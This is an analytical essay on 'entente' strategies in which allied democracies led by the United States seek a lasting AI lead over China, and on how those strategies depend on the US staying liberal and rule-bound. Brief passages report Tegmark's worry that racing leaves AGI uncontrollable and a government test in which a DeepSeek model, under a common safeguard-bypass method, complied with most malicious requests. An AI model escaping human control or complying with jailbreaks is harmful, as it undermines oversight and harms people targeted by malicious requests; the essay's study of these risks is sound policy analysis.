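# Democratic-coalition strategies for AI leadership and their reliance on a liberal United States

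## What a democratic-coalition strategy for AI is

A democratic-coalition strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) is a plan in which the United States and allied democracies gain and keep a lead in advanced AI over authoritarian rivals, chiefly China. Such plans are based mainly on the claim that advanced AI may give its owner overwhelming military and economic power, and that democracies should therefore have it first. In most versions, the coalition then uses its lead to set the terms on which the rest of the world gets the technology.

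The claim rests on what an authoritarian government might do in the same position. Dario Amodei, who runs the US AI company Anthropic, called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that past dictators had to fear coups and popular uprisings, but that a robotic army and police force programmed for perfect obedience would remove that fear and might let a ruler hold power for good. If so, a democracy that comes second cannot count on catching up later, because the winner may be able to prevent it.

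A decisive lead is an advantage so large that rivals could not resist the leader militarily or economically. Estimates of how many years ahead the leader must be are rough. Aschenbrenner thought one to three years could be enough, and perhaps only months if AI systems sharply accelerate AI research. Amodei used a figure of three years in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Both argue by analogy, Aschenbrenner from the 1991 Gulf War and Amodei from modern marines facing medieval swordsmen. Nobody can test either figure in advance.

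### The main versions and their readers

Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until it fired him. As The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* recounts, he published his 165-page series alongside the launch of an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), commonly meaning AI that matches human experts. He predicted in the series that the US government would take charge of building the most powerful systems by about 2027 or 2028, and he wanted an American-led alliance of democracies to hold the lead. He estimated that only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was coming, and he wrote for people outside that group.

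Four months later, Amodei gave the idea its best-known name, the "entente strategy", which he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, a US research organisation with long ties to the defence department. In this strategy, a coalition of democracies secures the AI supply chain, builds quickly, keeps key equipment from adversaries and shares the benefits with countries that support it. The entente takes up only a few paragraphs of his essay, which he wrote for general readers and which is mostly about medicine, poverty and work. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who opposes the plan, observed it gaining ground in national-security, AI-safety and technology circles, where he said some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

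Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, turned from the benefits of AI to its dangers. Fortune (2026) described it as a call to US policymakers and industry. His June 2026 essay restated the coalition as a list of policies, including free trade in chips between members and a duty on every member to reject AI-powered repression. He framed the essay mainly in terms of US policy because Anthropic is an American company. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the regulatory framework that Anthropic released with the essay is also meant first for the US federal government.

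Think tanks and governments have also proposed alliances. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (July 2024) proposes to the United States and its allies a coalition whose members would regulate dangerous AI at home, share AI's benefits, and withhold chips from states that stay outside and undercut the rules. It leaves open whether every member must be a democracy. A report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) calls for US leadership to ensure that the world runs on "trusted democratic technologies". Its recommendations to the US government include continued partnership with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, neither of which is a democracy.

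The US government's version is Pax Silica, a supply-chain pact. AFP's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* (2025) lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel as partners at its launch in December 2025. The official description, carried in The Daily Star's *US launches pact for AI supply chains*, refers to them as countries that host the most advanced technology companies. This criterion is industrial, so a US-led technology bloc built on it need not be a coalition of democracies.

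Aschenbrenner, Amodei and O'Keefe all cite "Atoms for Peace" as a precedent. In his December 1953 speech of that name, President Eisenhower set out a policy of promoting peaceful nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. The later non-proliferation system offered countries help with civilian uses in exchange for forgoing nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner considers this the only approach that has been shown to work. O'Keefe is more careful with the comparison because AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

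### Powerful AI, compute and export controls

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and works alone on tasks that last hours, days or weeks. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, separately or together. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

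The plans treat AI as a strategic asset because a state could run many copies of it. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei imagined a state with a hundred million copies assigning ten million each to military strategy, weapons research and intelligence work. He also expected slow experiments, scarce data, laws and human habits to delay progress, so a lead in AI might take years to become a lead in weapons or wealth. Aschenbrenner builds his case on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. This stronger assumption partly explains why his military forecasts are more dramatic.

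All of this needs compute, the advanced chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Compute appeals to governments because it is physical, which makes it easier to control than knowledge. Aschenbrenner thought someone could pass on the essential recipe for a leading model in a one-hour call, but nobody can smuggle a large data centre across a border.

The supply chain for the chips spans several countries. Nvidia, in California, designs the leading ones. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactured 90 percent of advanced AI chips when O'Keefe wrote in 2024, and its only major competitors were Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Printing the finest circuits requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Firms in Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain hold key patents or supply equipment and silicon wafers. According to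 O'Keefe, the United States and its allies together account for more than 90 percent of the chain's value.

So few firms can do this because each step requires enormously expensive facilities and expertise that takes decades to build. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, describes several layers of the chain as near-monopolies or duopolies with no viable substitutes in the near term, and concludes that almost no state can be self-sufficient. The United States also depends on its partners, because American AI companies need Taiwanese factories and those factories need Dutch machines.

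Export controls take advantage of these bottlenecks. They forbid companies to sell listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. The United States uses such controls to keep the best AI chips, and the equipment for making them, away from China. It needs allied governments to adopt matching rules because some of the equipment comes from their companies. Controls can leave a rival short of the newest hardware without stopping it altogether. Aschenbrenner, who supports them, still saw a reasonable chance in 2024 that China would make adequate chips of its own in large numbers, at higher cost.

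The same instrument also creates a ranking among friendly countries. Carnegie Endowment (2025) favoured sorting countries into tiers with different access to American chips, but wanted India, Israel and Poland to get better treatment than the Biden administration had proposed. Poland belongs to both NATO and the European Union, so its case suggests that an alliance with the United States does not by itself secure a place in the top tier.

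Money is the other reason the plans centre on the United States. Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* cites an estimate of nearly $286 billion for US private investment in AI in 2025, more than 23 times China's reported total, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. No group of middle powers could match American spending. A coalition of democracies without the United States would be a different and much weaker project, so the character of the US government matters more to the plans than that of most other members.

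### What "democratic" covers

A "liberal" United States here means a liberal democracy, which combines competitive elections with courts, a legislature and civil liberties that constrain the executive. The word does not refer to the American left. An electoral democracy also has competitive elections, but the winner faces no strong constraint until the next one. Backsliding happens when an elected government gradually weakens democratic institutions, without needing a coup and possibly by legal steps alone.

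Hungary in the 2010s is the standard example. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution without other parties. It passed a new constitution the next year, narrowed the powers of the Constitutional Court, and cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out many senior judges at once. It also rewrote the electoral law, and in 2014 it kept two thirds of the seats with about 45 percent of the vote. Opposition parties kept campaigning and sometimes won, as in Budapest in 2019.

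Orbán's supporters cited his repeated victories as proof that Hungarians approved. His critics replied that his government had so much influence over courts, media and election rules that elections were no longer fair. The two sides disagreed about whether Hungary was still an electoral democracy, but it is much harder to dispute that the constraints on the executive had weakened.

The distinction matters for an AI strategy because the powers that Amodei and Aschenbrenner worry about in a dictator's hands, such as mass surveillance and obedient machines, are powers of the executive. Elections every few years do little to control how those powers are used from day to day. Judges, legislators, journalists and officials who can refuse an order provide that control, and democratic backsliding weakens them first.

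### Why "rule-bound" is a separate property

A state is rule-bound if its government obeys its own law and keeps its commitments to other states even when doing so hurts its interests. Democracy helps, because a legislature that ratifies treaties and courts that enforce them make it harder for a leader to abandon them. But voters can elect a government that promised to drop its predecessor's agreements, and a parliament can break a commitment by an ordinary vote.

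Aschenbrenner suggests modelling the inner alliance on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. The following year Roosevelt agreed with Churchill that full collaboration would continue after the war. But in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended most nuclear sharing with Britain. Many of the legislators who voted for it did not know about the secret wartime promises. Britain lost its access through ordinary legislation, without anyone rigging an election or defying a court.

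Partners faced a milder form of the problem in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that ad hoc US licensing of new AI models was creating uncertainty abroad, while the European Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. Such uncertainty is less serious than a broken commitment, but it has some of the same effects on a government that must plan its cyber defences around American models. O'Keefe had already suggested that allies might want formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the more powerful members.

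### Three questions for every text

A reader can ask three questions about any of these strategies. Does the author state that the plan relies on a liberal United States? Does the author consider that the United States might not remain liberal? Would the proposed remedy still work if the US executive caused that failure?

The first question matters because an author who refers to "democracies" throughout may be assuming, without saying so, that the United States will remain one. On the second question, a discussion of what happens to the coalition if democracy decays in the United States, which has most of the data centres, counts for more than a general remark that democracies sometimes decay.

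The third question is the hardest to answer, because every remedy needs somebody to carry it out. The executive enforces federal statutes and issues export licences, and court orders depend on its compliance. Expulsion from the coalition is a serious threat to a small member that imports all its chips, but it is much less clear who would expel the United States, or what the other members would have left if they did. A paper written for the US government will naturally propose things that government can do, so a poor answer is not necessarily a sign of carelessness. A good answer names someone outside the executive with the means and motive to act, such as a Congress that withholds money, a company that refuses a contract, or an ally that stops supplying machines.

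## The argument step by step, and where it needs a liberal United States

The strategies share one causal argument. The United States and its allies deny rivals advanced chips and the tools for making them. With more compute than its rivals, the coalition builds better models, and those models speed up AI research, which widens its lead. The coalition then uses that lead to gain military and economic strength, offers benefits to outsiders that join, and sets rules meant to outlast the lead.

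Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, covers nearly the whole sequence and gives figures for several parts of it. The figures come from an interested party, because Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that export controls hold back.

### Denying chips and chipmaking tools

Export rules, officials to enforce them, and matching rules in allied countries should together produce a large gap in compute. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* names the Netherlands and Japan as the main partners in restricting chipmaking equipment.

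Anthropic reports that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The figures match those in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. McGuire, who supports the controls, multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it was likely to make. The figures come from his most generous case for Huawei, in which it makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. His median case gives Huawei under 3 percent, falling to 1 percent by 2027, so Anthropic did not use the estimate that best supports its argument.

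Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reached a similar result by a different method. It estimated how much memory Huawei could get from Chinese manufacturers, stockpiles and smuggling, including both the high-bandwidth memory used in leading AI chips and a slower substitute, then calculated how many chips that memory would support. Its median estimate for 2026 was 1.5 million Huawei chips against 5.9 million from Nvidia, with each Huawei chip rated at roughly one-seventh the performance of an Nvidia chip. That puts Huawei's share of the computing power below 4 percent, or at 6 percent at the high end of the estimate.

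But Huawei's output is only part of China's compute, because Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips. The Washington think tank CSIS compares countries' compute in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, as do the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Why America Wins* and the Institute for Progress, another think tank. Their results differ widely because they count different things.

| US advantage over China | Source | What the figure counts |
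|---|---|---|
| About 3 to 1 | CSIS | Number of AI chips in each country at the end of 2025, ignoring quality |
| About 5 to 1 | AI Futures Project | Share of the world's AI compute, including smuggled chips |
| About 11 to 1 | Anthropic, citing "one study" | Compute available if the United States tightens its controls |
| 21 to 49 to 1 | Institute for Progress | Compute produced in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling |

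Anthropic's figure of 11 therefore describes a possible future. At present, Chinese companies can still get or use restricted chips despite the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. When Anthropic wrote, US export law covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad, so it did not prevent this.

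Washington can also weaken the export controls itself. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and a rule followed in January. Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could manufacture that year. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* put the cap at 890,000 chips, enough to raise China's total processing power by over 250 percent.

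According to McGuire, officials made the decision because they worried that Huawei was becoming a real competitor, which would make the controls less useful. Nvidia, which wants the sales, also describes China as competitive. A spokesperson said in The Wire China that China's ability to produce competitive AI systems at scale "is a fact". But according to the same article, Huawei would fall far short of Nvidia's output even on Nvidia's numbers. Whoever is right, no democratic institution failed here, since an elected government can lawfully loosen export controls. A government could also keep them tight without being liberal.

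### Turning compute into better models

In this step, compute, researchers, data and money produce a lead in model quality. McGuire considers China equal or superior to the United States in talent, electricity and everything else except compute. Anthropic argues that Chinese researchers cannot simply make up the difference with better methods, because finding such methods takes many experiments, which need chips.

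The US lead in models is modest so far. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two.

The difference came largely from the choice of tests. CAISI fixed its list of tests beforehand and included some with unpublished questions, which are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. It then used a method from exam marking, in which the chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve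 times DeepSeek's.

Other rankings show a closer contest. According to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Stanford's AI Index put the best US model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by September, after US companies released newer models. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

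Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, came fourth in October with 55 points on the index maintained by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that this put it above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). A single month's ranking is weak evidence about the size of the lead.

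Converting scores into months adds more uncertainty. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models at irregular intervals and that two models seldom have identical scores. An analyst has to compare the Chinese model with the next US model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth curve, and each choice gives a different lag.

The gap also varies by skill. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading US models. A general index that ranked Kimi K3 third in the world may therefore understate the US lead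 in abilities with military uses.

Even so, the United States has several times China's compute, but it leads by well under a year on most general measures. Anthropic blames the small lead on leaks in the controls and on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. Anthropic says that stopping both the leaks and the distillation may make it possible to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

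Extra compute may also produce a smaller lead than assumed in the argument, because methods spread quickly. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged closed ones by only about four months since January 2026. The controls have leaked throughout the period observed so far, so we cannot tell from the evidence which explanation matters more. A 24-month lead is still shorter than the three years that Amodei used in June 2026 for a decisive lead, so the strategy needs something to widen the gap.

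### Widening the gap through AI research

The leader uses its best models to do AI research and design their successors, which speeds up progress. In Anthropic's account, an advantage in compute compounds into better algorithms, which compound into "a durable lead in AI itself".

An example shows what this requires. Suppose the United States and China each advance by one unit of capability a month, and China is seven months behind. American models then become good enough to double the US pace. If China can never do the same, the gap grows from seven units to 19 within a year. But if China's pace also doubles once its models reach the same level, that happens after seven months, when the United States is 14 units ahead. Both countries then advance at two units a month. The capability gap has doubled, but China is still seven months behind.

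AI research therefore lengthens the lead in time only if the follower cannot speed up in the same way. A shortage of compute might prevent the follower from doing so, which is why chips are central to the argument. Access to American models would help the follower, and in Anthropic's unfavourable scenario for 2028, Chinese companies use them for their own research. Limited compute could also slow the leader. McGuire notes that the compute used in a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and researchers still need chips to test better ideas.

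### Gaining military and economic strength

Better models have no strategic value until people use them. This step requires the models, data centres to run them, and armed forces and businesses willing to change how they work. It should produce better weapons, better intelligence and faster growth.

Anthropic expects military gains to come quickly, with new abilities in targeting or drone coordination reaching the field "in weeks, not years". Its best evidence comes from software. After gaining access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Amodei's own expectation of long delays seems more realistic where a state must build factories or retrain an army. Anthropic acknowledges that China could also gain by using slightly weaker models more widely. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* agrees that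 compute favours the United States but treats the competition as about more than compute.

Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike, or block every missile fired in return. The attacker could not test its plan in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, the United States might gain a very large lead over China but never a decisive one.

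US politics also begins to matter directly at this step, because the government now controls systems for surveillance, cyberattack and autonomous force that it can use against its own population as well as against a rival.

### Offering benefits to outsiders that join

The coalition offers chips, models and economic help, and promises that access will continue. In return it gains members, customers and political support. Anthropic describes a cycle in which the coalition's lead in AI makes it more attractive to join, and new members strengthen that lead.

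A cheaper rival offer could break the cycle, because many governments may not need the best AI. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 less expensive to run than a comparable US model on five of seven tests, and Anthropic worries about Huawei and Alibaba data centres that sell second-best AI at low prices.

The promise itself is the other weak point. A country that joins gives up something immediately, perhaps Chinese equipment or an AI programme of its own, while the benefits arrive over many years. Once the country depends on American systems, the United States can change the terms. The American Action Forum reports that the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026. A government may have sound security reasons for doing so, but a partner that had built its services on those models would still lose access to them.

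### Setting lasting rules

Finally, the coalition uses its economic and military power to establish standards, treaties and institutions. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China does not match the US models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use this "breathing room" to set the rules.

One or two years is a short time to negotiate anything durable, and a rival that catches up might ignore rules it had no part in writing. Anthropic expects an "ongoing contest for advantage" rather than a race with a finish line. If that is right, the coalition has to renew its lead repeatedly, and the United States has to remain a trustworthy leader for much longer than the first two years.

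### The four conditions

The strategy requires the United States to be liberal at the start. Export controls would work under any U.S. government, but the reason for wanting the United States ahead in AI is its liberal political system. Without that reason, a Dutch or Japanese government that gave up sales to China would only be helping one powerful state against another.

The argument requires that the AI lead not itself undo American democracy. This condition matters at the step from better models to military strength, because obedient machines could replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order.

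The United States must also stay liberal for as long as its lead is decisive. This matters most for lasting rules, because whoever governs during those years writes and enforces them. A president who takes office in the eighth year of a ten-year lead inherits the full advantage, whatever the people who built it intended.

Finally, the United States must follow rules in its dealings with other states, or its offer of benefits is worth little. A liberal country can meet every other condition and still fail this one, as the United States did in 1946 when Congress cut Britain off from nuclear cooperation.

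Turning compute into models, and using those models to speed up research, requires none of these conditions. This may be why American politics gets little attention in the more technical versions of the argument. Anthropic's paper lists political stability as one front of the competition but sets it aside.

### How likely a liberal United States has to be

The strategy is a bet on what kind of country will hold the lead, and a little arithmetic shows how good the odds must be. Let V_L be the value of a lead held by a liberal United States, V_I the value of one held by an illiberal United States, and V_A the value of the best alternative to the strategy. Let p be the chance that the United States stays liberal. The strategy beats the alternative if

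p × V_L + (1 − p) × V_I > V_A

When V_L is greater than V_I, this rearranges to

p > (V_A − V_I) / (V_L − V_I)

The values here are illustrative. If V_L is 100, V_I is 10 and V_A is 55, the threshold is 45 divided by 90, so the strategy beats the alternative if p is above 0.5. If the alternative is better, with V_A at 70, p must be above 0.67.

If V_A is 5, the alternative is worth less than a lead held by an illiberal United States. The threshold then falls below zero, so the strategy is the better choice at any p, even if the United States is certain to become illiberal. If V_A equals V_I, the strategy is better at any p above zero.

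Much of the dispute is therefore about which alternative the strategy is compared with, and people who agree completely about American politics could still disagree about the plan. Someone who expects permanent Chinese domination as the alternative, and considers it worse than an illiberal American lead, doesn't need to estimate the health of US democracy to prefer the strategy. But someone who thinks a US–Chinese agreement or a lead shared by several democracies is achievable needs a high p before the strategy looks attractive.

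The threshold also depends on V_I. With V_A at 55, it rises from 0.5 to 0.7 if an illiberal American lead would be a catastrophe worth −50, and falls to 0.25 if safeguards abroad would limit the damage so that V_I is 40. Partners can therefore improve the bet by building such safeguards, even if nothing changes in Washington.

How high p is depends on how long the lead lasts. If the United States has the same risk h of ceasing to be liberal in each year, its chance of staying liberal for T years is

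p = (1 − h)^T

Over ten years, small differences in the yearly risk become large ones.

| Yearly risk (illustrative) | Chance of staying liberal for 10 years | Enough if V_A is 55? | Enough if V_A is 70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.82 | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| 8% | 0.43 | No | No |

The formula leaves out recovery, although countries sometimes restore weakened institutions. It also treats liberal democracy as either present or absent, when backsliding is gradual. The risk might not be constant either. If it were 2 percent a year for five years and then 8 percent a year for five more because the lead had weakened domestic checks, p would be about 0.60, the same as with a steady 5 percent.

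The threshold also assumes that the United States wins the lead. If its chance of winning is only 70 percent and a failed attempt is worth zero, the required p rises from 0.5 to about 0.76 when V_A is 55. Two well-known objections concern this part of the bet, and both would apply even if the United States were certain to stay liberal.

### Whether anyone could control the AI

Tegmark thinks the strategy leads to a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He argues that an entente almost guarantees a Chinese effort in response, that both sides will then neglect safety to stay ahead, and that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. In the formula, V_L falls towards V_I, because a country's political system hardly matters once the country has lost control of its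 AGI.

He gives several reasons for expecting control to lag behind. Most safety work trains models not to say harmful things, which does not show that their goals are acceptable. The first AGI will probably combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and research on controlling such combinations was primitive when he wrote in 2024. Companies also spend much less on control than on capability. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan.

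His alternative is "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals such as medicine or safer driving. Each country would adopt safety standards in its own interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. AGI developers would have to give quantitative guarantees before releasing a system, or before developing it if it might be uncontrollable. The United States and China could later align their standards and press other countries to follow. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* quotes a later post in which Tegmark criticised a camp of safety advocates for wanting to race to superintelligence "safely".

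Supporters of the entente generally accept that loss of control is possible, but argue mainly that a comfortable lead makes it less likely, because a company with a rival close behind feels pressure to release models early. Anthropic adds that the rival may be less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. When CAISI tested models with a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for US models.

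This reply works only if the leader gives up some of its lead to be more cautious. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the lead grows and there is time to set rules, but the scenario doesn't include a slowdown by US companies. The United States would also have to scale quickly to win the lead, which is the stage that worries Tegmark.

Another reply to Tegmark is that his alternative may not be available. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that conventional arms control suits AI badly because military and civilian systems are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into each side's secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree on ways to make military AI distinguishable. Tegmark's plan relies less on inspection at first, since each country regulates itself, but it relies on China seeing the danger as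 he does. One reader commenting on his post thought the crux was whether loss of control is more dangerous than near-permanent authoritarianism. Someone who fears authoritarianism much more could accept a good part of Tegmark's case and still want the democracies to race.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to protect itself make a rival feel less safe. The rival responds, and both may end up in more danger. Washington can see chip controls and rapid AI development as insurance against Chinese domination, while Beijing can see them as preparation for American domination. Amodei's 2024 description of the entente gives Beijing's reading some support, since it includes military superiority and the isolation of adversaries until they abandon the competition.

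The gravest version ends in a preventive attack. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. Fearon may be right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, but a Chinese government that expected to lose its deterrent might still strike before that happened. Miles Brundage similarly warns about leaders who feel they must strike first. An attack could also take the form of sabotage, cyberattacks or assassinations, which could slow a rival's programme while leaving the rival unsure whom to punish.

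Defenders of the strategy reply that China was competing anyway. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 programme and its national chip investment fund years before the export controls, so the controls did not start the competition, though they may have intensified it. Anthropic also says that talks on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. Beijing might bargain with a much stronger opponent, but it might equally conclude that it has to act before the gap becomes permanent.

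Sarah Kreps disputes the assumption that speed is the main danger. She thinks the riskiest period is before AGI arrives, when neither side knows what the other can do, and that faster and more open development could shorten it. That openness is hard to reconcile with an entente. Mueller's options for discouraging an attack include hiding and hardening AI facilities, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival through transparency or shared technology. A coalition that hides its data centres and withholds its chips gives up much of its ability to reassure its rival.

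## Amodei and Anthropic on an entente of democracies

Amodei proposed the entente in October 2024 as a way for democracies to prevail over autocracies. By 2026 he was also warning that democracies could misuse the advantage it would give them. His essays and an Anthropic policy paper show how one prominent supporter of the strategy came to address its reliance on a liberal United States.

### The original entente

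In the political section of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says he expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but sees "no strong reason" to think it will favour democracy or peace, because it could also make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

Amodei separates conflict between countries, which the entente addresses, from the struggle between democracy and autocracy inside each country. The entente's members would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". Military superiority would be the stick, and the carrot would be a share in AI's benefits, offered to more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". He hopes that even adversaries would eventually accept this bargain, and that a temporary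 lead could become an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Outsiders can qualify without becoming democracies if they support what the coalition promotes, which in practice depends on its strongest members. If a US government lost interest in promoting democracy, the coalition's rewards and threats would still give outsiders reasons to go along.

Amodei's footnote on the forthcoming RAND paper gives no author or date. Tegmark also links the name "entente" to RAND, but neither reference shows that RAND published the paper. Amodei's fullest account of the coalition, from June 2026, doesn't cite RAND or use that word.

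Amodei is more hopeful about the struggle inside countries. He thinks democracies could counter propaganda from autocracies and open channels of information that dictators cannot block, if democracies control the most powerful AI. He imagines every dissident carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. In existing democracies, AI might make court decisions more impartial and help people claim public services they are entitled to. It might also monitor courts and police for violations of basic rights, "making constitutions more self-enforcing". He admits that these are "somewhat vague ideas".

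The 2024 essay thus relies on a liberal United States without saying so. Amodei mentions "frequent (and recent) backsliding" in the world, but he doesn't ask what would happen if a member of the entente backslid while it held the lead. The self-enforcing constitution is the closest thing to a remedy, but a government would have to install it in its own courts and police stations, and a government that wanted to escape its constitution would have no reason to do so.

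### Democracies as the second threat

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. The essay did still support the coalition, but it also warned that the coalition's own members might become the threat, which Amodei's 2024 account of the entente had not done.

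Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei thinks AI could free a dictator from relying on people who might disobey. The dictator could use autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice from what Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", after the nineteenth-century German chancellor. Some of these tools have legitimate uses in defence, but he worries that they tend to favour autocracies. He writes that autonomous weapons also bring "a greatly increased risk of democratic governments turning them against their own people".

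He then ranks the possible abusers by their access to AI, their existing political power, and their history of repression. The Chinese Communist Party comes first and "democracies competitive in AI" come second, ahead of non-democratic countries with large data centres and of AI companies such as his own. He says the United States has better AI than China, so China must rank first because of its autocratic government and record of repression. If the US record worsened, the gap between the two would narrow.

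Democracies normally have safeguards that prevent their armed forces and intelligence agencies from acting against their own people. Amodei's American examples are the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of federal troops to enforce domestic law. He argues that because AI tools need so few operators, a government might use them to get around these laws and the norms behind them. He adds that some safeguards are "already gradually eroding in some democracies", but doesn't name the countries. He compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which people need to fight disease but which can also attack the body.

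Amodei also describes a slower danger to democracy, which rests partly on the economy's need for the population. If AI did most of the work, ordinary citizens would lose that leverage, and a small group of very rich people might control government policy without needing soldiers or drones. He worries that this has already begun. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2 percent of US GDP at its height, equivalent to about $600 billion today, and Amodei put Elon Musk's at roughly $700 billion.

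Here Amodei names the United States. Spending on data centres makes up a substantial part of US economic growth, which ties the financial interests of technology companies to the political interests of the government. Amodei sees the results in the companies' reluctance to criticise the government and in the government's support for "extreme anti-regulatory policies on AI". An administration could also oppose regulation because it wants faster growth. Whatever its motive, companies that depend on its goodwill are less likely to refuse an improper request.

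### The January remedies and who would enact them

Amodei aims several of his remedies at other countries. He would deny chips to China, supply AI to the defence and intelligence agencies of the United States and its allies, build an international taboo against AI-enabled totalitarianism, and treat the worst abuses as crimes against humanity. At home, he would use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

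This rule excludes domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. Autonomous weapons and strategic advice are harder cases, because democracies may need them to defend themselves. Amodei mainly fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Amodei thinks existing law may not be enough. For example, the US government could probably record every conversation people have in public without violating the Constitution. Until recently it could not have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil-liberties laws or "maybe even a constitutional amendment". For the most powerful systems, he suggests oversight "perhaps involving branches of government other than the executive".

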